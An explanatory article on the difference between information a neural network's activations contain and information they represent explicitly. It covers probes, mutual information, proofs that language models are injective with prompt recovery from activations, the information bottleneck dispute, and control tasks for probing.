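# Information-theoretic sufficiency and explicit representation in neural networks

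## What is the difference between containing information and representing it?

Information-theoretic sufficiency and explicit representation are two standards for judging what a neural network's internal activity holds about its input. The activity is sufficient for a fact if someone who saw only the activity could, in principle, work out the fact as well as someone who saw the whole input. It represents the fact explicitly if a simple operation, specified in advance, can extract the fact from it. A network can easily meet the first standard and fail the second. Much of the vocabulary comes from neuroscientists and philosophers of mind, who noticed the same difference in brains and minds before researchers noticed it in artificial networks.

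A neural network takes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, as a list of numbers and transforms it through a series of layers. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights set by training, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The results are that layer's activations. The next layer does the same with those activations, and so on until the output. A large language model computes thousands of unlabeled activations for each word at each layer.

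To find out what information a network's activations contain, researchers train probes. A probe is a separate model, usually a small one, that takes activations as input and predicts a property the researcher has chosen, while the network itself stays fixed. For example, a probe might predict parts of speech. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in other sentences, so its part of speech depends on context. A researcher runs sentences through the network, records the activations at each word, and pairs them with the part of speech that linguists have marked for that word. The researcher then trains the probe on most of these pairs and tests it on the rest. If the probe does much better than guessing on the test sentences, the activations contain information about part of speech, but it is much harder to say what else follows from the score.

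### Information and sufficiency

Information theory gives "hold information" an exact meaning. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a property Y, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The topic of a page that is equally likely to deal with any of four topics has an entropy of 2 bits, and a property that never varies has none. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows the activations Z:

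H(Y | Z) = Σ p(z) H(Y | Z = z)

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

If the activations narrow the four topics down to two equally likely ones, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 1 bit. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that mutual information is the natural quantity for a probe to estimate. Its formula contains only probabilities and has no term for the computation needed to get from z to y. The value is therefore the same whether that computation is trivial or would take longer than the age of the universe.

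The data-processing inequality limits what computation can do to this quantity. For any function f,

I(f(Z); Y) ≤ I(Z; Y)

Processing data can preserve or lose information about Y, but cannot add any. A network's activations Z at any layer are a function of its input X, so I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y). In a network that recognises animals in photographs, the raw pixels therefore contain at least as much information about the animal as the final layer does, even though the answer is easier to read from the final layer.

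Activations are sufficient for Y when they lose nothing about it:

I(Z; Y) = I(X; Y)

Activations are sufficient for a property Y when the probabilities of Y's possible values are the same given the activations as given the full input. Sufficiency is always relative to a property and to a distribution of inputs. It is also easy to achieve. A layer that copies the input is sufficient for every property, and so is any layer from which someone with unlimited time could reconstruct the input. Mathematicians have proved that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, almost always have such layers. Machine-learning theorists therefore tend to ask for more than sufficiency. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the word "representation", describes one common ideal that pairs sufficiency with minimality, so that the activations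 contain everything relevant to the task and nothing else.

A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s implies that a sufficient representation is as useful as the original input for making decisions, if computation takes no time or money. Suppose someone has to choose an action, and the payoff depends on the action and on Y. If Z is sufficient for Y, the best expected payoff they can get from seeing Z equals the best they can get from seeing X, whatever the payoffs are. This is because what they see affects the best choice only through the probabilities it gives to the values of Y, and those probabilities are the same whether they see X or Z. The theorem assumes that the person can act on the exact probabilities p(y | z), however hard they are to work out. When computation takes time or money, two sufficient representations can be worth very different amounts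 to the same person.

### Two coins and a cipher

A small example shows how much the two standards can differ. Let a and b be independent tosses of a fair coin, written as 0 or 1. A network receives the pair (a, b), and one of its layers has two activations, z₁ = a and z₂ = a XOR b, which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they agree. The property of interest is b.

| a | b | Activations (z₁, z₂) | Best linear regression | A linear threshold | Small non-linear network |
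|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The layer's two activations, a and a XOR b, together determine b, which is 1 exactly when they differ. Observing both reduces the uncertainty about b from 1 bit to zero, so I(Z; b) = 1 bit, the same as for the input, and the layer is sufficient for b. But neither activation alone carries any information about b, because b is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 given the value of either one.

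A linear regression predicts b as w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + c, using the weights and constant that minimise the squared error. Because b has zero correlation with each activation, and the activations have zero correlation with each other, the best weights are both zero and the best constant is 0.5. The regression therefore predicts 0.5 in all four cases and explains none of the variance in b.

A linear threshold, which outputs 1 when the weighted sum w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + c is above zero and 0 otherwise, does somewhat better. With the sum z₁ + z₂ − 0.5, it gets three cases right and fails on (1, 1). No choice of w₁, w₂ and c gets all four right. The sum would have to be positive at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so w₂ + c > 0 and w₁ + c > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. It would also have to be zero or less at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, which contradicts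 the first result.

A non-linear network with two hidden units can compute b from z₁ and z₂. The first unit computes max(0, z₁ − z₂), the second computes max(0, z₂ − z₁), and the network adds the results. The sum is 1 when the activations differ and 0 when they agree, so it always equals b.

The same layer, with the same one bit of information, can therefore score zero, three quarters or one, depending on the decoder and the metric. If the layer had held (a, b) instead, it would have carried exactly the same information, and a weighted sum could have recovered b without error. One more step of computation converts the original layer into (a, b). This step adds no information, as the data-processing inequality requires, but it changes what a simple decoder can extract.

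The layer is a tiny cipher in which a XOR b is the message b encrypted with the key a, and the layer stores both the encrypted message and the key. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) apply encryption to a whole document. Encryption with a fixed key turns different documents into different ciphertexts, so it loses no information, and the encrypted document has exactly as much mutual information with its topic as the readable one. This is because mutual information doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to extract the topic, even if that requires breaking the cipher without the key. (If the key is instead random, as long as the message, and not kept, the information is lost, just as a XOR b without a reveals nothing about b.) Hewitt and colleagues also consider replacing every sentence with a unique number. The number has the same mutual information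 with any property of the sentence as the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, but nobody would train a part-of-speech tagger on the numbers. They conclude that a probe should measure usable information, meaning what a specified family of functions can extract, because BERT is useful for making properties accessible.

### What "explicit" has meant

The idea that form matters as well as content is older than probes. In *Vision* (1982), a founding book of computational neuroscience, David Marr defined a representation as "a formal system for making explicit certain entities or types of information", plus the rules for applying that system to a particular case. He gave the example of the number thirty-seven, which is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The Arabic numeral makes explicit how the number breaks down into powers of ten, and the binary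 numeral how it breaks down into powers of two. It is easy to see from an Arabic numeral whether a number is a power of ten, and hard to see whether it is a power of two; in binary the reverse is true. Marr argued that any notation makes some information explicit at the expense of other information, which may be quite hard to recover. The notation also determines which operations are easy. Multiplication is fairly simple in Arabic or binary numerals and hard in Roman ones, though all three can represent the same numbers.

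Marr's examples leave open how hard information must be to recover before it stops being explicit. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh took up that question in "When is Information Explicitly Represented?" (1990). He described computation as the process of making implicit information explicit. For example, a person who works out the cube root of 125 moves from a description that is not explicitly about 5 to one that is. In a later encyclopedia entry, he tied the degree of explicitness to how much computation it takes to recover the information, and added that a system need not represent information even implicitly if recovering it would take a prohibitive amount of computation. On this view, the encrypted document represents its topic only to a reader with the key, because the amount of computation needed depends on the reader's resources.

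Under Kirsh's proposed test, information is fully explicit if the system can access it in constant time, that is, in a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the expression. This may be too strict. Longer sentences take longer to parse, so hardly any English sentence would pass, yet a written sentence is about as explicit as anything gets in the ordinary sense of the word.

An older usage in philosophy defines explicitness by structure. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) contrasts Kirsh's approach with that of Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that thinking consists of operations on symbols. For them, a mind represents something explicitly only if a distinct physical unit encodes it by virtue of its own syntax, as a word on a page does. This definition fits neural networks poorly, because the same units often help store many contents at once. The two definitions give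 different answers in the coin example. There, b is not explicit in Fodor's sense, because no single activation in that layer stands for it, but it is very nearly explicit by Kirsh's measure, because one comparison recovers it.

Most work on neural networks now uses a definition of representation that came from neuroscience, where information is called "explicit" if a linear decoder can recover it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain why. A linear decoder computes a weighted sum of the activity in a brain region and applies a threshold, which is roughly what a single neuron can do with the signals it receives. If a linear decoder can recover some property, a neuron further along could therefore read it in one step. The same argument applies to artificial networks, because each layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the previous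 layer's outputs. The standard example of information that is present but not explicit is object identity in the retina. The retina's signals must contain the identity of the object in view, since people can recognise objects by sight, but the brain needs several further stages of processing before a linear decoder can recover it.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that a linear decoder applied to a brain region's activity has to distinguish cats and dogs that were not in its training set before anyone can say that the region makes the category explicit. Distinguishing one particular photograph of a cat from one particular photograph of a dog shows almost nothing about the code, because two different images produce different patterns of activity everywhere, including in the retina.

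There are also reasons to doubt the linear criterion. Baker and colleagues point out that single neurons can do non-linear things, so it may be too strict for brains. It may also be too lax, because neurons connect to only some of their neighbours and a weighted sum over a whole region may require connections that don't exist. For artificial networks, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a given model, layer, dataset and definition of the property. One of its examples, which resembles the two coins, is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. In 2023, linear probes on its activations distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the label was instead whether a piece belonged to the player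 about to move or to the opponent. A piece's colour is the XOR of whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum handles XOR badly. A researcher who had tried only the first label might have concluded that the board was not linearly represented.

It seems best to call a property explicit only with respect to a specified operation, because a claim that leaves the operation out has little content.

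### Four claims that "represents" can hide

The word "represents" is used even more loosely. Baker and colleagues found that on the broadest usage, common in machine learning, any non-constant function of some data represents it, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use a much stricter definition, in which a pattern of activity represents something only if its function is to convey information about that thing to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. "The network represents Y" may therefore mean any of at least four things.

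1. The information is present: I(Z; Y) is above zero, and at the upper limit Z is sufficient for Y.
2. The information is easy to extract: a probe of a stated, limited kind can recover Y, or can learn to do so from little data.
3. The network uses the information: later computation depends on it, so that changing it inside the network changes what the network does.
4. The information forms part of a world model: the network has internal states that correspond to the states of whatever the data describe, and that meet further conditions, on which authors differ.

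Information must be present in a layer if it is easy to extract from that layer or if the network uses it there. Presence doesn't guarantee either of these, as the two coins show. If the network's output simply repeats the first activation, b is present in the layer but has no effect on anything the network does. If the later layers instead compute whether the two activations differ, the output is b itself, even though a linear regression on that layer would have found nothing. Information can also be easy to extract but unused. For example, a rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in a form that any linear decoder could read, while the rat finds its way to the food without using it.

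*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. The paper reports a similar pattern in language models, where a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much the property it decodes matters to the model's behaviour. It therefore recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected, which a probe alone cannot show.

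A network can also use a piece of information without having a world model. Suppose the two coins lie on a table and the network reads instructions such as "turn over the second coin" before reporting b. One network might keep an internal state for how the coins lie and update it after each instruction, so it could answer correctly on sequences that were not in its training data. Another might have memorised an answer for every starting position and sequence of instructions in its training data. Its output would still depend on b, and both networks would give the same answers on the training sequences.

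## Do a network's activations keep all the information in its input?

In theory, the activations of most networks that researchers probe keep all the information in the input. This only requires that different inputs always produce different activations. Someone with unlimited time could then list every possible input with its activations, and look up which input produced a given set of activations. This works however small the differences are and however the layer arranges them, so a network can meet the condition before training.

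### Distinct sentences, distinct embeddings

Pimentel and colleagues made the argument for BERT, which turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the whole sentence. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT never produces the same embedding for two different sentences, or for two positions in one sentence. Let S be a sentence, BERT(S) the sequence of its embeddings, and T any property of the sentence or its words. Under the assumption, some function BERT⁻¹ recovers the sentence from the embeddings. Applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

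I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first inequality holds because BERT computes the embeddings from the sentence, and the second because BERT⁻¹ computes the sentence from the embeddings. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal, and I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S)). T could be a word's part of speech, the sentence's topic, or whether its number of letters is prime. The proof uses no other fact about BERT, so it applies to any encoder that gives different sentences different embeddings. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that if probing means estimating mutual information, a perfect probe would measure a property of language rather than of BERT, namely how much information sentences contain about their grammar.

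They assumed this because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible embeddings. If BERT drew each embedding at random from a Gaussian distribution, the probability of ever drawing the same one twice would be zero. But BERT doesn't draw its embeddings at random, so the assumption needed a proof. A network whose weights are all zero has the same uncountable space available, yet it gives every sentence the same embedding. Transformers also contain steps that merge different inputs. For example, many subtract the mean from a list of activations, which turns both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) into (−1, 0, 1).

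### Why two prompts almost never collide

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most current chatbots. These models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute the activations at each token from that token and the ones before it. The activations at the last token determine the model's prediction of the next one. Nikolaou and colleagues call it a collision when two different prompts produce exactly the same activations at their last tokens. They proved that, for prompts up to any fixed length, the probability that a model has any collisions is zero.

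The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations r as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A collision is a point where h is zero. A transformer's operations are sums, products, exponentials and other real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. Combining real-analytic functions gives another one, so h is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

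To show that h isn't zero everywhere, it is enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last activations. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can switch off the layers, so that the last activations are just the token's vector plus its position's vector, and give the two tokens different vectors. If the prompts differ only earlier, we can set an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, so that the last position takes its information almost entirely from the first token that differs.

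Training starts from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, so the probability of drawing weights from a set of measure zero is zero. This remains true for all pairs of prompts together, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many pairs.

The probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps. Each step of gradient descent replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the model's error and η is the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that this map is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero, so it can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it onto a thin surface. The weights therefore keep a continuous distribution, under which a collision has probability zero. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the argument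 to each layer separately and to other smooth training methods such as Adam. The proof doesn't cover some common practices, including clipping large gradients and training with low-precision numbers.

A collision is easy to build on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same vector. The theorem also requires analytic activation functions, which excludes max(0, x) because of its corner at zero. This restriction matters little for current language models, because all 18 that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, use analytic functions.

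Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six language models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, compared about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions at any layer. They counted a pair as a collision if its activations were less than 0.000001 apart. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found none. Prompts with very similar activations tended to be near-copies, such as two pieces of code that differed only in the blank lines at the end.

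### Recovering a prompt from its activations

If the activations identify the prompt, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, a, b and c, and the secret prompt is "a b". Someone has a copy of the model and one layer's activations at both positions.

1. They run the model on "a", "b" and "c", and compare the activations with those at the first position. Only "a" matches.
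2. They run it on "a a", "a b" and "a c", and compare the activations with those at the second position. Only "a b" matches, so that is the prompt.

This takes at most six tests. In general, the number of tests is at most the length of the prompt times the size of the vocabulary, because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, so SIPIT uses gradient descent to estimate which vector would have produced the observed activations, and tries the tokens with the nearest vectors first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked, but took over an hour.

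In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reran the published code on GPT-2 and also got every prompt right. Their own method, which chooses a token only after the gradient search has finished, recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search that checked more candidates. When it chose the wrong token, the right one was usually near the top of its list, so the failures came from the search and not from missing information.

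SIPIT needs the activations at every position. The theorem implies that the activations at the last position are enough to identify the whole prompt, but they can't be used to check the first token separately from the rest. The obvious method is to guess entire prompts. For a 20-token prompt in the three-token vocabulary, that could take 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) tests, compared with 60 for SIPIT. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

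### Noise and rounding

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, so any difference between activations counts, however small. Suppose a network's only activation is 0.5 when a fair coin lands heads and 0.500000000001 when it lands tails. The activation carries 1 bit about the coin. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added, the mutual information drops to about 10⁻²¹ bits, and someone who sees only the noisy activation can do almost no better than guess how the coin landed.

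How much error a set of activations can tolerate depends on the smallest distance between any two of them. Von Strauss proved that errors smaller than half this distance cannot make two activations collide, but larger errors can, by moving the two closest activations to their midpoint. SIPIT tolerates noise up to a similar limit.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the theorem can't hold exactly for a network run on one. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations at the last token. At 16 bits each, they can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values. Picking one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible sets of activations. The model accepts prompts more than thirty times that long, so some prompts must produce identical activations. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, however, and the argument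 doesn't show that two texts a person might write would ever do so.

Coarser rounding gives some ordinary texts identical activations. Von Strauss rounded the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no collisions in his sample of prompts at 8 bits, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding the weights has a different effect, because the network can still compute its activations with more precision. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, and SIPIT still recovered every token.

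Activations can also become too close together to distinguish without any deliberate rounding. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions about how a transformer encodes position, repeating the last token of a sequence once more changes the last activations less and less as the sequence gets longer. In the language model Gemma 7B, adding another 1 to a string of about 50 ones changed them by close to the smallest amount that the number format could register. Under the theorem, the difference can stay above zero at every length and still become too small to survive rounding. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, Gemini 1.5 began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits.

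Rounding can spoil a computation even when the activations remain distinct. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example from an earlier theoretical design for a transformer. The design represents position i by the vector (i, 1, −i, −1), scaled to length one, and finds that position by picking the vector whose inner product with this one is largest. With exact numbers, the best match for position 7 is itself. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, the vectors for 6 and 7 begin (0.699, 0.116) and (0.699, 0.100). These still differ, but the vector for 7 now has a larger inner product with the vector for 6 than with itself, so the transformer reads the wrong symbol.

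### Image classifiers that lose nothing

Many researchers used to think that image classifiers succeed by gradually discarding details that don't matter, such as the lighting or the exact position of a dog. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested whether a network has to lose information by building one that couldn't lose any until its final step. Each block of i-RevNet splits its activations into two halves, x and y, and outputs

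(y, x + F(y))

where F is an ordinary small network. (Some blocks also rearrange the numbers, which is easy to undo.) To invert the block, one reads y from the first half, computes F(y), and subtracts it from the second half to get x. This works even if F itself loses information. For example, let F(y) = max(0, y − 4), x = 3 and y = 5. The block outputs 5 and 4. Since F(5) = 1, the original x must have been 4 − 1 = 3. Some ciphers use the same construction, so that the recipient can undo the encryption.

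Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared them with the standard classifier ResNet and the partly reversible classifier RevNet.

| Network | Invertible before the final step | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | No | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | No | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, larger version | Yes | 181 million | 24.7% |
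| i-RevNet, smaller version | Yes | 29 million | 26.7% |

Keeping all the information in the input reduced accuracy somewhat when the number of parameters was similar, but not when the network was much larger. A network can therefore classify well without discarding information. Images of the same class still moved closer together from layer to layer, and the classes became easier to separate with a linear classifier. The mutual information between the activations and the class was the same at every layer, so it can't measure this improvement.

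### A dispute about compression

A well-known theory of deep learning made the opposite prediction. According to the information bottleneck theory, a good layer T keeps information about the answer Y and discards the rest of the input X. Formally, it minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets how much the answer matters. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that I(X; T) fell during much of a small network's training, and suggested that this compression helps to explain why deep networks do well on new data.

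Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that I(X; T) could not have fallen. The network was deterministic and its activation function was strictly increasing, so different inputs produced different activations for almost any weights. Because the network had 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X; T) was 12 bits at every layer throughout training. If the inputs had varied continuously, I(X; T) would have been infinite.

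The earlier studies had sorted each activation into one of a limited number of bins and calculated the mutual information from the bins. This treats two inputs as identical if their activations fall into the same bins. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with narrower bins, and the curves approached the constant 12 bits. The original estimates had fallen because training moved the activations for inputs of the same class closer together, until many of them shared a bin, even though the amount of information in the activations stayed the same.

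Goldfeld and colleagues built networks that add random noise to each activation, both in training and in use, so that I(X; T) could change. It then measures roughly how many inputs one can tell apart despite the noise. A little noise hardly affected accuracy. A network that recognised handwritten digits made 50 errors without noise and 51 with a noise level of 0.1, but 2,200 with a level of 0.5. In some of the noisy networks, the mutual information fell during training as the activations for inputs of the same class clustered together. Goldfeld and colleagues also found evidence that this compression may not be why networks do well on new data.

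*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) takes the other side and reports compression using bins that adapt to the activations. It accepts that the true mutual information is infinite, and treats binning as a way of adding noise. Both sides therefore agree about the true mutual information but disagree about what a binned estimate can show. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, notes more generally that the theory relies on information measures that become trivial in deterministic networks, the kind most people use. Any figure below the maximum depends on a choice of noise or bins, so it means little unless the researcher also reports that choice.

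### When sufficiency is a finding

Sufficiency can be informative when a network has to discard some of the information in its input. Suppose a network reads 100 coin tosses one at a time and can carry only one bit of memory from each toss to the next. It can't remember all the tosses, but it can keep track of whether the number of heads so far is even or odd. If its memory is sufficient for that property, we learn something about what the network keeps, because the same bit could have stored the first toss instead. Theorems about what an agent must remember to act well concern limits of this kind.

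Noise can force a similar choice. Suppose a network has three activations, each of which holds a 0 or a 1 that noise flips 11% of the time. If the network stores a different coin toss in each, it keeps only half a bit of information about each toss. If it stores the same toss in all three, a majority vote recovers that toss about 97% of the time, but the other two tosses are lost.

Sufficiency can also fail because a layer hasn't received the whole input. In a decoder-only transformer, the activations at "love" in "love is blind" can't be sufficient for the word's part of speech in the sentence, because they don't depend on the words that follow. BERT's activations at "love" can be sufficient, because they depend on the whole sentence.

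These limits probably matter little at the last token of a prompt of ordinary length, and the theorem holds even before training. The activations of a transformer with random weights are almost certainly sufficient for the grammar, topic and language of any prompt it receives. Sufficiency in a trained transformer is therefore no evidence that it has learned anything about grammar.

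## When a probe succeeds, has it found the property or learned the task?

If a layer keeps all the information in a sentence, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn to predict any property of the sentence from that layer. The probe's accuracy depends both on how the layer arranges the information and on how much the probe learned from its labelled examples, and a single score doesn't show how much each contributed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving the same probe a second task with random answers, which it can only get right by memorising them.

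### A task that only memorisation can solve

To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, a researcher draws a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary. The word then keeps that tag in every sentence. For "love is blind" and "people love dogs", the labels might be:

| Sentence | Word | Part of speech | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| love is blind | love | noun | adverb |
| | is | verb | noun |
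| | blind | adjective | noun |
| people love dogs | people | noun | verb |
| | love | verb | adverb |
| | dogs | noun | adjective |

"Love" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in the other, but its control label is "adverb" in both. Grammar and meaning don't predict the control labels, so learning the label for "dogs" doesn't help a probe predict the label for "cats". The probe has to identify each word from its activations and output the label it memorized for that word in training.

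Each word has to keep the same random label across sentences. If every occurrence got a fresh label, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, however well it memorised. With fixed labels, the best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus lucky guesses on the others. Hewitt and Liang drew the labels with the same frequencies as the real tags, so that guessing is about equally accurate in both tasks.

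The selectivity of a probe is the difference between its two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a layer puts nouns in one region and verbs in another, a probe can learn the boundary from some of the words and classify the rest correctly. The control labels have no such regions, so the probe has to memorize the label for each word separately. If a probe predicts parts of speech well but control labels poorly, its success on parts of speech is probably due to how the layer arranges the words.

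Hewitt and Liang's second control task is for dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the word that a given word depends on. In "people love dogs", for example, "dogs" depends on "love". The control task randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules, so that it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 whose two main layers read each sentence in both directions. The simplest probe was linear for parts of speech and bilinear for dependencies. A bilinear probe scores each pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations. The other probes had one or two hidden layers.

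| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, limited | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer, limited | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
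| Two hidden layers, limited | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer differed in accuracy by only 0.1 points on real parts of speech, but by more than 21 points on random tags. The larger probe could have reached most of its score by memorising words, and its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it did. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

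On dependencies, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random rules than on English grammar. But the larger probes were clearly more accurate on the real task, which suggests that a bilinear probe can't read some of the information about sentence structure in ELMo. Hewitt and Liang therefore accept that a researcher might sometimes prefer a larger probe. The dependency control is probably easier than the part-of-speech control, because each word has only three possible rules but 45 possible tags, so the selectivities for the two tasks aren't comparable.

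The lower half of the table shows probes that Hewitt and Liang deliberately limited. For parts of speech, shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity for parts of speech, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words, but it made the dependency probes much less accurate. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, was especially useful for dependencies.

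Dropout, which switches off a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time. It did little for the selectivity of probes with hidden layers, but it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. (The paper's prose gives 16.7 as the figure without any constraint, but it comes from the probe with dropout.) Stopping training early made little difference in part-of-speech tagging. No method worked across a broad range of settings, so finding a selective probe with hidden layers takes some searching.

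### Which layer is better at parts of speech?

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two, along with an untrained layer that receives ELMo's word vectors but has random weights. The linear probe gave these results:

| Activations | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
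| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on ELMo's first layer are 0.6 points more accurate than probes on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is closer to the word vectors that ELMo starts from, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use that as a clue to its part of speech. The word is harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on whatever ELMo has computed from the context.

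This is a plausible explanation, but the reversal comes almost entirely from the control task. A layer could gain selectivity by making words harder to tell apart, without arranging parts of speech any better. The dependency results are also less consistent across probes than Hewitt and Liang say. With a bilinear probe, the second layer was slightly less selective than the first (6.2 against 6.7) and about five points less accurate.

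The comparison with the untrained layer is more convincing. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1 on the untrained layer and 97.0 on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone shows no benefit from ELMo's training. But the probe's selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained layer and 8.8 on ELMo's, which suggests that it relied more on memorised words with the untrained layer.

### Untrained networks and small training sets

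Researchers used untrained networks as a baseline before control tasks were introduced. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed both trained LSTMs and LSTMs whose weights were still random. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. They also varied the number of labelled sentences used to train the probe. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy for the first layer of each network. The trained network is a language model trained on 63 million sentences, and the lookup table returns each word's most frequent tag in the training data.

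| Probe's training data | Lookup table | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 40,000 sentences) | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

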